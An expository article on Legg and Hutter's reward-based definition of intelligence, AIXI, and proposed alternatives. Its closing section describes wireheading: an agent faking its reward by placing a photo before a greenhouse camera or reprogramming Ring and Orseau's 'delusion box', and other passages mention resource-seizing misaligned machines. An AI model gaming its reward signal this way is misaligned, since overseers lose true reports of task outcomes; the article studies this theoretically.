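# The Legg-Hutter definition of intelligence, its reliance on reward, and proposed replacements

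## What Legg and Hutter's definition says

The Legg-Hutter definition of intelligence is a mathematical formula that assigns a number to any system that acts, such as a person, a dog or a computer program. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, two machine learning theorists, published it in full in 2007. They called the number universal intelligence, but other writers usually call it the Legg-Hutter score. Its symbol is the Greek letter Υ (upsilon). A system's score is the total reward it can expect to earn, averaged over every environment that a computer could simulate, with simpler environments counting for more.

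Reward is a number that the environment sends the agent at every step to indicate how good its situation is. The formula measures success only by reward. This reliance on reward makes the formula precise enough to prove theorems about, but it has also drawn much of the criticism. Philosophers and computer scientists have described agents that seem able but score low, agents that seem stupid but score high, and goals that no stream of rewards can convey. Some of these critics would repair the formula, and others would define intelligence without reward.

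### From seventy definitions to one sentence

Legg and Hutter started from an informal definition in words, which was already in place in their two-page paper *A Universal Measure of Intelligence for Artificial Agents* (2005). *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) presents the material behind it, some 70 definitions: 18 from dictionaries, encyclopedias and professional bodies, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. Some are very short. W. V. Bingham defined intelligence as the ability of an organism to solve new problems, and H. Woodrow defined it as "the capacity to acquire capacity".

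Legg and Hutter found three recurring features of intelligence. It is a property of an individual interacting with its surroundings, it is related to success at some goal, and it depends on how well the individual adapts to goals and surroundings it could not foresee. They combined these into an informal definition, which equates intelligence with "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

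A survey cannot prove a definition right, and Legg and Hutter accept that it is hard to call any definition objectively correct. In their main paper, *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they base their argument on ten selected definitions that they thought similar in outlook, then try to show that the others fit or fall short. For example, a statement signed by 52 experts lists reasoning, planning, abstract thought and quick learning. Legg and Hutter answer that such capacities matter because they help an agent reach its goals, so they treat intelligence as the effect of these capacities and leave open which ones an agent needs. They set aside Lewis Terman's definition, the ability to carry on abstract thinking, because it only moves the problem to defining abstract thinking. They also leave out the limits on time or computing power that several AI researchers had included in their definitions.

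Robert Sternberg, whose definition is among the ten in the survey, described intelligence as skill in achieving "whatever it is you want to attain in your life", and added that people want different things. The goals in his definition are the person's own, a detail that Legg and Hutter's formula leaves out. Their informal definition mentions goals without specifying whose they are, but a formal definition has to specify this.

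### Why the agent gets a reward

In the formal version, an agent and an environment take turns without end. The environment sends a percept, and the agent replies with an action. This setup doesn't yet give the agent a goal. Legg and Hutter grant that an agent without one might be intelligent in some abstract sense, but nobody could observe its intelligence, and it would have no practical consequences. So the agent needs a goal and some way of knowing what that goal is.

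Legg and Hutter give the agent its goal through rewards, much as people train animals with well-timed treats. They split each percept into an observation, which can be anything, and a reward, which is a number. The agent always tries to collect as much reward as possible, but the framework leaves open what triggers the reward, which might be winning a game or solving a puzzle. Legg and Hutter reject building the goal into the agent because that would limit each agent to one goal, and they wanted agents that a tester could set to many different tasks. Explaining the goal in words would require too much of the agent, since even a dog or a cat understands little of such an explanation.

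The arrangement comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn from rewards. One drawback, which Legg and Hutter mention when they discuss tests on animals, is that a subject may do poorly either because it cannot do the task or because it never found out what the task was.

Legg and Hutter's worked example is the Two Coins Game. In each round someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and the player guesses whether 0, 1 or 2 will show heads before the coins settle. The player wins both coins for a right guess and nothing otherwise. The player is the agent, and its actions are the three guesses. The environment is whatever tosses the coins and pays out. The observation is the number of heads, and the reward is one dollar or zero.

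In this description, only the environment makes a right guess good. If the house starts paying for wrong guesses instead, the goal reverses, even though the coins and the player stay the same. The formalism treats this as a second environment. Legg and Hutter state that specifying an environment is enough to set an agent any task. The agent is only a rule for choosing actions, so the formalism cannot record that the player would rather see many heads than win money.

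Hutter (2003) had explained more bluntly why reward passes only from the environment to the agent in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, an introduction to his ideal agent AIXI. He wrote that humans will eventually be the agent's environment, and that they "want to dictate what is good and what is wrong". Legg and Hutter concede that it would be more accurate to have a separate goal system between the agent and the environment that gives out the rewards, but they treat it as part of the environment for simplicity.

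The notation is light. Write oₖ, rₖ and aₖ for the observation, reward and action in cycle k. The environment moves first, so a history runs o₁r₁a₁o₂r₂a₂ and onwards. The agent is a function π that gives the probability of each possible next action, given everything so far:

π(aₖ | o₁r₁a₁ … oₖrₖ)

The environment is a function μ that does the same for the next percept:

μ(oₖrₖ | o₁r₁a₁ … aₖ₋₁)

The agent and the environment can both depend on the whole past, and neither has to be deterministic. The agent may be a program, an incomputable function or a person pressing buttons.

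In the Two Coins Game with fair coins, after a guess of 0, μ gives probability 1/4 to "no heads, reward 1", 1/2 to "one head, reward 0" and 1/4 to "two heads, reward 0". (The formula printed in 2007 mistakenly gives each losing percept the combined probability of all the losing percepts, but this doesn't affect the argument.) After a guess of 1, the chance of winning is 1/2, so the best agent for fair coins always guesses 1. A more flexible agent would count the heads and change its guess if the coins looked biased, but this helps only if the bias is fairly strong. If each coin lands heads with probability p, two heads come up with probability p² and exactly one with probability 2p(1−p), so 2 is a better guess than 1 only when p exceeds 2/3.

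### How to add up the rewards

An agent's success in one environment is the sum of its rewards, so which of two agents is more successful can depend on how many cycles are counted. Legg and Hutter compare two agents. The first quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every cycle. The second explores for 80 cycles, averaging 0.2, and then earns 1.0 in every cycle. After 100 cycles the first agent leads by about 90 to 36. The second catches up at cycle 640, and after 1,000 cycles it leads by 936 to 900.

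The usual remedy is to discount future rewards by multiplying the reward i steps ahead by γⁱ, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.95, the agent in effect plans about 20 steps ahead. A reward of 0.7 counts for about 0.42 if it is ten steps away and about 0.004 if it is a hundred steps away. Legg and Hutter objected that, for any γ, some task requires planning further ahead. Planning five moves ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess. They also wanted a single definition of intelligence, and each choice of γ would produce a different one.

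So they moved the burden onto the environments. Only environments whose rewards can never add up to more than 1 take part. The value of agent π in environment μ is then the plain expected total:

V(π, μ) = E(r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …) ≤ 1

The letter E stands for the expected value, taken over all the histories that π and μ can produce between them.

The original Two Coins Game fails this condition because a player can keep winning dollars without limit. It passes if the prize starts at 1/2 and halves each round. With fair coins, an agent that always guesses 1 then has a value of 1/2, one that guesses at random has 1/3, and one that always guesses 0 has 1/4. Half the total prize is in the first round, so a player who needs ten rounds to detect a bias has almost nothing left to win. Prizes of 1/(n(n+1)) in round n also add up to 1 but leave that player much more. The score includes both versions as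 separate environments. The environment therefore sets the balance between early and late reward, just as it sets the goal.

### Which environments count, and for how much

Legg and Hutter interpret "a wide range of environments" as the widest range they think workable. They include every computable environment, meaning one whose probabilities a computer program can calculate. They reject the larger set of all probability measures because most of its members have no finite description and too little structure for an agent to learn anything from them. A computable environment can still behave randomly. For example, a very short program can calculate that each side of a coin comes up half the time, although no program can predict a run of tosses. Legg and Hutter add that no known law of physics is incomputable in this sense, so the class should include the real world.

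There are infinitely many computable environments, and no uniform distribution exists over an infinite list, so they cannot all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter choose the weights using Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Intelligence tests already depend on this principle. When asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10. The polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers and continues with 58, but an examiner would mark 58 wrong.

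Sound reasoning can still fail in a particular case. In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, a questioner lays out twenty $10 notes and points to them one at a time. He hands over the note if the player answers "yes" and pockets it if the player answers "no". By the thirteenth note any sensible player answers "yes", but the questioner pulls out a gun and shoots the player. A player who had missed the pattern might have answered "no" and survived. Legg and Hutter want a score on which good reasoning does better on average, which requires giving simple environments more weight than contrived ones.

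Their measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity. Fix a universal Turing machine U, an idealised computer able to run any program, and call it the reference machine. The complexity of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program p that makes U print x:

K(x) = min { length(p) : U(p) = x }

A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short loop can print it. A long record of coin tosses almost always has a complexity close to its length. To apply the measure to environments, Legg and Hutter make a numbered list of all computable environments and define K(μ) as the complexity of μ's number.

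Each environment then gets the weight 2^(−K(μ)), which halves with every extra bit. The Two Coins Game with fair coins needs only a short program, so its weight is relatively large. If the coins' bias takes a hundred arbitrary digits to write down, the program grows by about 330 bits and the weight falls almost to zero. A complex environment can still be easy, however. Legg and Hutter describe a world whose intricate web of causes makes it enormously complex, but in which the agent receives the maximum reward whatever it does, even if it does nothing. The weights depend on complexity rather than difficulty because Occam's razor concerns how simple a model of the world is, not how easily an agent can do well in it.

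Let E now stand for the set of all computable environments with bounded rewards. The formula is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

with the sum running over every μ in E. In words: take the agent's expected total reward in each environment, multiply it by the environment's weight, and add up the results. Legg and Hutter use a reference machine on which no program forms the beginning of another. This keeps the total of the weights at or below 1, and the score therefore lies between 0 and 1.

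The weights depend on the reference machine, so the choice of machine can change how agents rank. A tester can also change the weights on purpose. In *Tests of Machine Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) suggest replacing K(μ) with K(μ|D), the complexity of μ given a body of knowledge D, such as Wikipedia. This would give more weight to environments that resemble the human world.

The weighting has met with some resistance outside the field. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) approves of tying intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as the basis for the weights. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025) points to a more basic assumption, that performances in different environments can be compared on one scale. The example from intelligence tests does not fully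 answer either objection. It shows that people regard some preference for simple patterns as clever, but it does not single out a factor of two per bit. For that factor, Legg and Hutter rely on the fact that a bit has two values and on the strong theorems about prediction that hold for this weighting.

### How the score ranks some agents

To show that the formula behaves sensibly, Legg and Hutter apply it to a series of agents, from very weak to ideal. An agent that acts at random scores near the bottom. Its score is above zero because some environments give reward whatever the agent does, but it fails to exploit any regularity, however simple. Deep Blue, IBM's world-champion-level chess computer, also scores badly. Its value in the chess environment is very high, but that environment has a small weight, and Deep Blue gets almost no reward in the rest.

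A very simple learner that keeps a table of which reward followed each action, for each observation, beats both. Nine times in ten it takes the action with the best record, and otherwise it picks one at random. Many environments contain some pattern that such a table can record.

The plain table does fail in some easy environments. Legg and Hutter describe one with two actions, up and down, and an observation that is always blank. In cycle k the agent receives a reward of 2⁻ᵏ if its latest action differs from the one before, and nothing otherwise. The best policy is to alternate. The first reward can come in the third cycle, so an agent that alternates from the start receives 1/8 + 1/16 + 1/32 + ... = 1/4, while an agent that flips a coin averages half that. The plain table cannot express the rule because it has no column for the previous action. An agent whose table also covers the last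 two steps of the history can learn to alternate, so it ranks higher.

The agent with the longer memory still considers only the next reward, so it does badly in an environment modelled on a playground slide. At the bottom of the slide, the agent can rest, which gives a reward of 2⁻ᵏ⁻⁴ in cycle k, or climb, which gives none. From the top, it slides down in the next cycle whatever it does, and sliding in cycle k gives a reward of 2⁻ᵏ. Because resting has a higher immediate reward than climbing, the agent stays at the bottom. If it rests from the first cycle onwards, it collects 1/16 in total, whereas alternating between climbing and sliding would give it 1/3. Legg and Hutter's next agent picks the action with the highest estimated sum of the next two rewards, so it climbs and ranks higher.

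AIXI is the agent that scores highest under the definition. Like every agent in the framework, it does not know which environment it faces. It begins with all the computable environments as hypotheses, each with a prior probability proportional to 2^(−K(μ)), and after every percept it shifts belief towards the hypotheses that predicted the percept well. To choose an action, it considers all possible futures under all the remaining hypotheses and takes the action with the highest expected long-run reward. Hutter presents AIXI as a union of two older theories: sequential decision theory, which finds the best plan when the probabilities are known, and Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, which supplies the probabilities when they are not. In the Two Coins Game, AIXI's initial hypotheses would include fair coins, biased coins, coins that follow a hidden pattern and a house that pays for wrong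 guesses, and it would narrow these down by playing. No computer can run AIXI, because no program can compute K.

AIXI gets the highest score by construction. Its prior is the same as the weights in the score, and Legg and Hutter derived Υ from an ordering of agents that Hutter had designed around AIXI. AIXI's top rank is therefore not independent evidence that the formula captures intelligence. Legg and Hutter do not know how humans would score. Much of the brain is specialised for the human senses, and they think people might not score much higher than some learning algorithms.

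Legg and Hutter argue for their ranking of the simple agents but do not prove it. A table that covers two steps of history has many more cells to fill than one that covers none, so an agent using it learns more slowly and can receive less reward where the extra memory is useless. Legg and Hutter claim only that the more sophisticated agent does better in general, and they say that such comparisons are usually hard to establish by theory for more complex agents.

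Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, estimated the measure by experiment. They wrote random programs in BF, a programming language with eight symbols, ran each program as an environment and averaged the rewards that their agents earned. Short programs turn up more often in such a sample, so a plain average already gives them more weight. Legg and Veness had to drop the limit of 1 on total reward, because nobody can tell whether an arbitrary program will stay within it. They used rewards between −100 and +100 and trials of fixed length. They also used the first bit of each program to determine whether to reverse the sign of its rewards, so that a random agent scores zero on average.

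In trials of 100,000 cycles, the agents ranked in the order Legg and Veness expected. The random agent scored lowest, followed by one that tracks only the average reward of each action, then three variants of Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, and finally MC-AIXI, a computable approximation of AIXI. MC-AIXI did comparatively worse in shorter trials, apparently because its richer model of the world takes longer to learn. The result is reassuring but limited, because every agent except the random one was designed to maximise reward. The trial therefore could not show how the score treats a capable agent that pursues something else.

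### What a definition of intelligence should be like

Legg and Hutter also listed properties they wanted in any definition or test of intelligence, partly by adapting what psychologists expect of tests for humans. Eight of these properties matter most for the later debate.

| Property | Requirement | Why Υ should meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | It captures intelligence, and not some related quantity or a part of it | The formula translates a mainstream informal definition piece by piece |
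| Informative | It yields a value that allows comparisons between agents | Υ is a single number and does not depend on how other agents perform |
| General | It applies to anything from a fly to a learning algorithm | Any system with inputs and outputs can have a score, and every computable environment counts |
| Dynamic | It takes account of learning and adaptation over time | The agent has to discover the environment while acting in it |
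| Unbiased | It favours no culture or species | The weights come from the theory of computation and not from human school subjects |
| Fundamental | It will not need revision when technology changes | It rests on computation, information and complexity |
| Formal | It is as precise as possible, ideally in mathematics | It is an equation |
| Objective | It does not rely on anyone's opinion | No human judge takes part, unlike in the Turing test |

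Legg and Hutter say that their case for the formula's validity depends on the informal definition being reasonable and on the steps from it to the formula holding. One of those steps replaces "goals" with a reward signal. They also openly take a functional view, in which only performance matters, so even an absurdly large look-up table would count as intelligent if it scored well. They concede some bias, since changing the reference machine can change how agents rank, but they expect the effect to be small for highly capable agents and natural choices of machine.

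The formula fails one further item on their list, practicality, because nobody can compute K. Legg and Hutter defend this by comparing intelligence with randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity of any kind, although no finite set of checks can confirm that a sequence has none. If they defined randomness by a particular set of checks, someone could construct a regular sequence that passes them all. Legg and Hutter think intelligence likewise needs a clean definition first, and then better and better tests that approximate it.

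### The score in 2026

Nineteen years later, the score serves mainly as a conceptual yardstick. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind report whose fourteen authors include both Legg and Hutter, uses it to anchor three terms. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system about as capable as the median person on most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) outperforms large groups of human experts in virtually every domain. As an illustration of such a group, Genewein and colleagues imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. Universal AI is AIXI, at the top of the scale. Because the score is continuous, they see no need for exact thresholds, as long as ASI would score far higher than AGI.

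Legg and Hutter do not calculate a score for any system, and they describe their use of the measure as "not literal". Readers who find the set of all computable tasks too broad may narrow it to tasks of "current and future human interest". Strictly excluding all other tasks would invalidate many of AIXI's guarantees, so they also offer a softer version that uses probabilities. Both versions have a drawback by the 2007 standards, because choosing tasks for their human interest introduces a bias towards one species.

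Genewein and colleagues warn that the score applies to a learning algorithm over its whole lifetime, whereas a language model that has finished training is a different kind of object. A fair comparison would match the model with an AIXI that had received the same training data.

Reward has the same role as in 2007. Genewein and colleagues define an environment as a set of dynamics and a reward function, and the score still averages over all computable combinations of the two.

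## An able agent that pursues a different goal

The Legg-Hutter score gives odd results for an able agent that pursues a goal other than reward. Suppose that in some environment the action "up" gives a reward of 1 and "down" gives 0, and that rewards in successive steps are weighted 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to 1. An agent that understands this environment and tries to maximize reward always chooses up, so its value is 1. An agent that chooses at random has an expected value of 1/2. A third agent understands the environment as well as the first but tries to minimize reward, so it always chooses down and its value is 0.

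This environment alone is not enough to distinguish the third agent from a machine whose down button has jammed. Adding a second environment, in which down gives a reward of 1 and up gives 0, makes this possible if the agents have to find out which environment they are in. The reward-seeker presses up first, then stays with up if it gives a reward and otherwise switches to down. The reward-avoider also presses up first, but switches to down if up gives a reward and otherwise stays with up.

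| Agent | Value if up pays | Value if down pays | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeks reward | 1 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Presses at random | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Always presses down | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Avoids reward | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 |

The avoider runs the same experiment as the seeker and learns the same thing from it, yet it ranks below the jammed machine.

The same holds for the full score. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, observe that scoring very low is just as hard as scoring very high, because replacing each reward r with 1 − r turns a reward minimiser into a reward maximiser. (They discount rewards, as in the example above. Under the 2007 rule that total reward may not exceed 1, this replacement would produce infinite totals.) The lowest score therefore belongs to AIXI's "twin sister", their name for an agent that has the same beliefs as AIXI but minimises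 expected reward. No computable policy scores quite as low as this agent, just as none scores quite as high as AIXI. Even this agent scores slightly above 0, because one of the computable environments gives the full reward at every step whatever the agent does.

### Ability and willingness

The objection to the Legg-Hutter score is that it combines how well an agent can predict the results of its actions with whether it wants the reward. Tests on people have the same weakness. A child may take Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which the subject picks the shape that continues a pattern, without caring about the result. A low mark is then weak evidence that the child reasons poorly.

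A machine meant to make staples might instead make paper clips, designing its own tools and securing its own supply of wire. AI safety researchers call such a system misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its designers did not intend. In an environment that rewards only staples, it would receive no reward, so a measure based on reward would understate how capable it is.

Legg and Hutter required a goal because ability that an agent never applies would be unobservable and "of no practical consequence". That argument may apply to a child who hands in a blank sheet, but it does not apply to the reward-avoider, which acts at every step and whose success anyone can check. If each press has an even chance of producing a reward, an agent that presses at random goes twenty steps without reward about once in a million attempts. The paper-clip machine also has practical consequences, such as the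 missing wire.

Both agents meet Legg and Hutter's next condition, that intelligence takes effect when an agent "has an objective that it actively pursues". The agents no longer qualify after the following step, where Legg and Hutter fix the objective as maximising reward.

One could still defend the score as a measure of how well an agent does what a tester asks. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, told AIhub that a system with a general computational ability to maximise reward is intelligent "almost by definition". That is plausible, but it doesn't imply that an agent which earns little reward has little intelligence. The avoider would be a counterexample only to this second claim, but the claim must also be true for a low score to indicate low intelligence.

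### Rewards and punishments

Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, keep the score but let rewards run from −1 to 1, so that an environment can punish as well as reward. They pair every agent π with a dual agent π̄, which acts as π would if every reward so far had the opposite sign. Every environment μ likewise has a dual μ̄, which pays the opposite rewards. When the dual agent meets the dual environment, the actions are the same as in the original pairing and only the signs of the rewards change:

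V(π̄, μ̄) = −V(π, μ)

This carries over to the whole score if each environment has the same weight as its dual. Alexander and Hutter show how to modify a reference machine, given a suitable way of encoding histories, so that this is true. They borrow Legg and Veness's device of letting the start of each program determine whether to reverse the signs. The shortest program for an environment and the shortest program for its dual then have equal length, and it follows that

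Υ(π̄) = −Υ(π)

An agent that ignores rewards is its own dual, so its score equals its own negative and must be 0. In the two-button example, changing the losing payment from 0 to −1 turns the four averages into 1/2, 0, 0 and −1/2.

The avoider's score is now negative and equal in size to the seeker's. Alexander and Hutter consider dropping the sign and using |Υ| as the measure of intelligence. They compare the avoider to someone who gets every question wrong on a true-false test, which is as hard as getting every question right. They also quote Socrates in Plato's *Lesser Hippias*, who says that an ignorant person who wants to lie will sometimes tell the truth by accident, while a wise one can lie consistently. They call the two measures equally valid, with Υ measuring performance and |Υ| measuring the ability to push rewards consistently to either extreme.

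*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) has to make the same choice. It scores a policy against a known utility function, which assigns a value to a whole history or state of the world without needing a reward signal. In one example, the function gives +1 for reaching a piece of cheese and −1 otherwise. The method compares the policy with models of agents at every level of competence, and a policy that does as badly as possible can score as high for goal-directedness as one that does as well as possible. The paper argues that neither result is likely to be an accident, but concedes that one might prefer to call the worst-performing policy negatively goal-directed.

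An owner who knew that an agent's score was negative could make it useful by reversing its rewards, but it may be impossible to find out the sign. Alexander and Hutter describe an environment that gives a reward of 0.01, waits for the agent to type in a program, gives a reward of -0.51, then runs the program and gives a reward of 1 if it ever stops. If this environment and its dual have nearly all the weight in the score, the sign of some agents' scores depends on whether a given program stops, which no general procedure can determine. Alexander and Hutter leave open whether the sign is computable on any symmetric machine.

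Taking the absolute value does not raise the paper-clip machine's score. If it ignores rewards, its score on a symmetric machine is exactly 0, so the absolute value is also 0, the same as for the jammed button. Taking the absolute value also fails for an agent that Alexander and Hutter use in arguing for symmetry. This agent flips a coin at the start of each interaction and commits to acting either as π or as π̄. It may be extremely able on every run, but its expected score is 0. The absolute value therefore corrects the score only for an agent that consistently pursues the opposite of reward.

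### Goals that serve almost any end

Another proposed repair would measure an agent's ability without first identifying its final goal. An agent would count as intelligent to the extent that it tends to achieve intermediate goals that are useful for almost any final goal. The paper-clip machine and a staple machine, for example, would both need energy, raw materials and better tools. Writers on AI risk call these convergent instrumental goals, following Steve Omohundro's work on "basic AI drives".

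To apply the idea, one could place both machines in a series of workshops, each with a locked store of fuel, and record how much fuel each machine controls after a fixed time. Averaging the results across workshops, as in Legg and Hutter's score, limits the effect of bad luck in any one of them. Neither machine needs a reward signal, and their scores would be comparable even though they make different products.

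Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, offer some evidence that such behaviour is associated with having goals. They generated 10,000 small artificial worlds, each with ten states and four actions, in which an agent could always stay put. For half the worlds they computed the best policy for randomly drawn rewards, and for the other half they picked a policy at random. They then trained simple classifiers to tell the two kinds of policy apart. The most useful clue was whether a policy stayed put. Policies rated as more goal-directed stayed put less often and tended to move to states from which more other states were reachable. So, at least in these tiny worlds, policies optimised for an arbitrary goal were recognisably different from random ones. But Xu and Rivera were testing for the presence of a goal, and a measure of intelligence must also assess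 how well an agent pursues it.

The proposal has no formula yet, and it works poorly for short tasks. The two-button environments and single exam questions offer nothing to accumulate, so a system that deliberately gives a wrong answer to an exam question would still look like one that does not know the right answer. Someone also has to list which instrumental goals count and decide how to weigh fuel against tools. Empowerment, a mathematical measure of how much an agent can influence its future, is one attempt to replace such a list.

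A deeper difficulty is that an agent's final goal still affects its score. A very impatient agent has little reason to spend time collecting fuel. An agent whose only goal is to shut itself down as soon as possible would score close to zero, even if it did so with great ingenuity. The goal can also raise the score. An agent that likes building unusual arrangements of matter might discover useful physics by chance and gain more power than an equally able agent that prefers ordinary ones. These cases are rarer than those in which Υ fails, since most goals reward some preparation. But the measure separates ability from motivation only for goals that are long-term and open-ended enough.

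### When a goal explains behaviour

If an agent's goal is not given in advance, an observer has to infer it from what the agent does. Sutton took up this problem in a 2016 essay that starts from John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world. Matuschak's *Rich Sutton – The Definition of Intelligence* summarises Sutton's worry that the definition leaves unclear what it means to have a goal, and whether a thermostat has one.

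Sutton's answer draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that having a goal depends partly on the stance an observer takes towards a system. Someone who lives in a house does best to think of the thermostat as trying to keep a certain temperature, while a technician repairing it does better to think about its parts. Sutton therefore defines a goal-seeking system as one that is more usefully understood in terms of its outcomes than its mechanisms. By this standard, the reward-avoider has a goal as clearly as the reward-seeker does. But which description is more useful depends on the observer and their purpose, so the definition does not yet yield a number.

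The AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy has proposed a definition of goal-directedness. Such a definition must require more than that a policy be the best possible one for some utility function, because every policy meets that condition. For example, suppose a policy presses buttons in an order copied from an old telephone directory. Whatever the agent believes about the world, this policy is optimal for a utility function that assigns 1 to every history in which the agent presses exactly those buttons and 0 to every other history. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda: Status 2023*, Kosoy notes that Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann had used this kind of reasoning to argue that it is hardly possible to infer a utility function from behaviour alone.

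Kosoy disagrees, because the utility function in the example is contrived. Writing it down requires writing out the whole policy, so the supposed goal explains nothing. A real explanation would be shorter than the behaviour it explains. The goal of chess fits into a few sentences, but a program that achieves it against strong opponents has to be long or do a lot of computing.

Her definition makes this comparison in bits. A policy π has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if there are a prior ζ (the agent's supposed beliefs about its environment) and a utility function U such that, for every policy π′:

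if E(U | ζ, π′) ≥ E(U | ζ, π), then K(π′) ≥ D(ζ₀ ‖ ζ) + K(U) + g

Here E(U | ζ, π) is the utility that π can expect if the beliefs ζ are right, K is Kolmogorov complexity, and ζ₀ is Solomonoff's universal prior, the standard prior that favours simple hypotheses. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. In words, any policy that does at least as well as π must be at least g bits longer than the goal and the beliefs combined. If the goal takes 200 bits, the beliefs diverge from the standard prior by 50 bits, and the simplest policy that does as well takes 10,000 bits, then g is at least 9,750. For the directory policy with its contrived goal, K(U) is about as large as K(π), so g is about zero.

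This definition gives AIXI and its reward-minimising twin the same score. No computable policy matches AIXI's expected reward, so AIXI's goal-directed intelligence is infinite. The twin's is infinite too, because negating the utility function adds only a few bits to its description. Agents that always press up or always press down score almost nothing, because a trivial program performs equally well. A thermostat also scores almost nothing, because the goal "keep the room at 20 degrees" is no shorter than the rule "heat when it is below 20 degrees". Here Kosoy's measure differs from Sutton's view, in which the householder still finds the goal useful.

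Taken literally, the penalty on beliefs is too weak. For example, a prior could put 1% of its weight on ζ₀ and 99% on a world that rewards only pressing two buttons in one arbitrary sequence, a million presses long. This prior never falls below a hundredth of ζ₀, so the divergence is at most log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, however long the sequence is. If the utility function is the share of presses that are rewarded, any policy that does as well as reciting the sequence must reproduce about 99% of it, which takes over 900,000 bits for a typical sequence. A policy that only recites the sequence would therefore rank as highly intelligent.

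Kosoy's 2023 version, the Algorithmic Descriptive Agency Measure, avoids this. The beliefs must now be the universal prior of some reference machine, and the measure subtracts the joint complexity of that machine and the utility function. Building the million-press list into the machine adds about a million bits to this complexity, which cancels the gain. If an observer measures these complexities on a different machine, the result changes by at most a constant, so the measure depends much less on the observer than Sutton's account does.

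A reader of the 2023 article raised a different problem. A short program can search through possible plans for an absurdly long time and carry out the best one. Kosoy's measure can never give a computable policy a score much higher than the policy's length in bits, so this near-perfect optimiser would get a low score. Kosoy accepted the point and said that she regards the version with unlimited computing as a toy model.

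Her more realistic version replaces K with a measure that also counts computation. This measure is a weighted sum of the program's length, the memory needed to prepare the policy and to run it, and the logarithms of the time those two steps take. Because of the logarithms, searching through all strings of n bits adds about as much to the sum as storing n bits. A short program that depends on a long search can therefore still get a high score. The weights set how much time and memory count, and someone has to choose them.

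A high score also does not determine exactly which goal the agent pursues. Kosoy conjectured that if one policy is AIXI for two different utility functions, the two must be equivalent in a certain local sense. Another reader pointed out that changing the value of outcomes far from anything the agent would do leaves its behaviour the same. A program that plays Go to win, for example, would play the same way if it rated one strange losing position at −1.01 instead of −1. Kosoy agreed that the conjecture as stated was false and suggested ways to repair it.

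## An agent that can control its own reward signal

A capable agent that avoids reward scores low, and the opposite problem arises when an agent collects all the reward without doing its task. For example, a machine might look after tomato plants in a greenhouse. A camera photographs the plants, a program works out what share look healthy, and the machine receives this share as its reward. The machine can raise its reward by watering the plants and killing pests, but it could also hang a photograph of healthy plants in front of the camera. The reward would then stay at 1 while the plants died.

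AI researchers call this wireheading, after 1950s experiments in which rats neglected to eat because they preferred to activate a wire connected to their brains' pleasure centres.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), studied wireheading in idealised agents modelled on AIXI. They divide the environment into two parts. The inner environment is the ordinary world, such as the greenhouse. Between it and the agent is a delusion box, which can alter every percept before the agent receives it. Each action also has two parts, an ordinary action for the inner environment and a program d for the box. If the inner environment sends the percept oᵉ, the agent receives

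o = d(oᵉ)

The program initially passes everything through unchanged. The agent can replace it at any step, but the inner environment cannot access it. The agent does not know in advance that the box exists, but Ring and Orseau assume it has explored enough to consider the box's existence as likely as their arguments require.

They compare four agents, which all start from a universal prior ρ and plan perfectly. The agents differ in their utility functions and in which future steps they give weight to. In the table, ρ(h) is the total prior weight of all environments consistent with the history h.

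| Agent | Utility at each step | Future steps that count | Uses the box? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward it receives | The next m steps, equally | Yes |
| Goal-seeking | 1 when its observations meet the goal (at most once), otherwise 0 | All, with half the weight for each step of delay | Yes |
| Prediction-seeking | 1 if it predicts its next percept correctly, otherwise 0 | The next m steps, equally | Yes |
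| Knowledge-seeking | −ρ(h) | Only the step that is m steps away | Not consistently |

For the reward-seeking agent, let P be the probability it assigns to the box's existence, and let r̄ be the average reward it expects per step if it leaves the box alone. By programming the box to report a reward of 1, it can expect at least P per step. Without the box it can expect at most P·r̄ + (1 − P), even if a world that has no box would pay the full reward. So it uses the box at the latest when

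P > 1/(2 − r̄)

If gardening earns 0.5 per step, the agent turns to the box by the time it is two-thirds sure the box exists. If gardening earns 0.9, it may wait until it is about 91% sure.

The goal-seeking agent might have the goal of seeing a ripe tomato. Its utility depends only on its observations, so a forged picture is as good as a real tomato. If the shortest sequence of observations that meets the goal takes n steps, using the box to forge it is worth at least P·2⁻ⁿ, where P is the probability that the box works. Growing a tomato in l steps is worth at most 2⁻ˡ, so the agent prefers the box whenever P exceeds 2ⁿ⁻ˡ. If forging the sequence takes three steps and growing the tomato takes ten, any P above 1/128 is enough.

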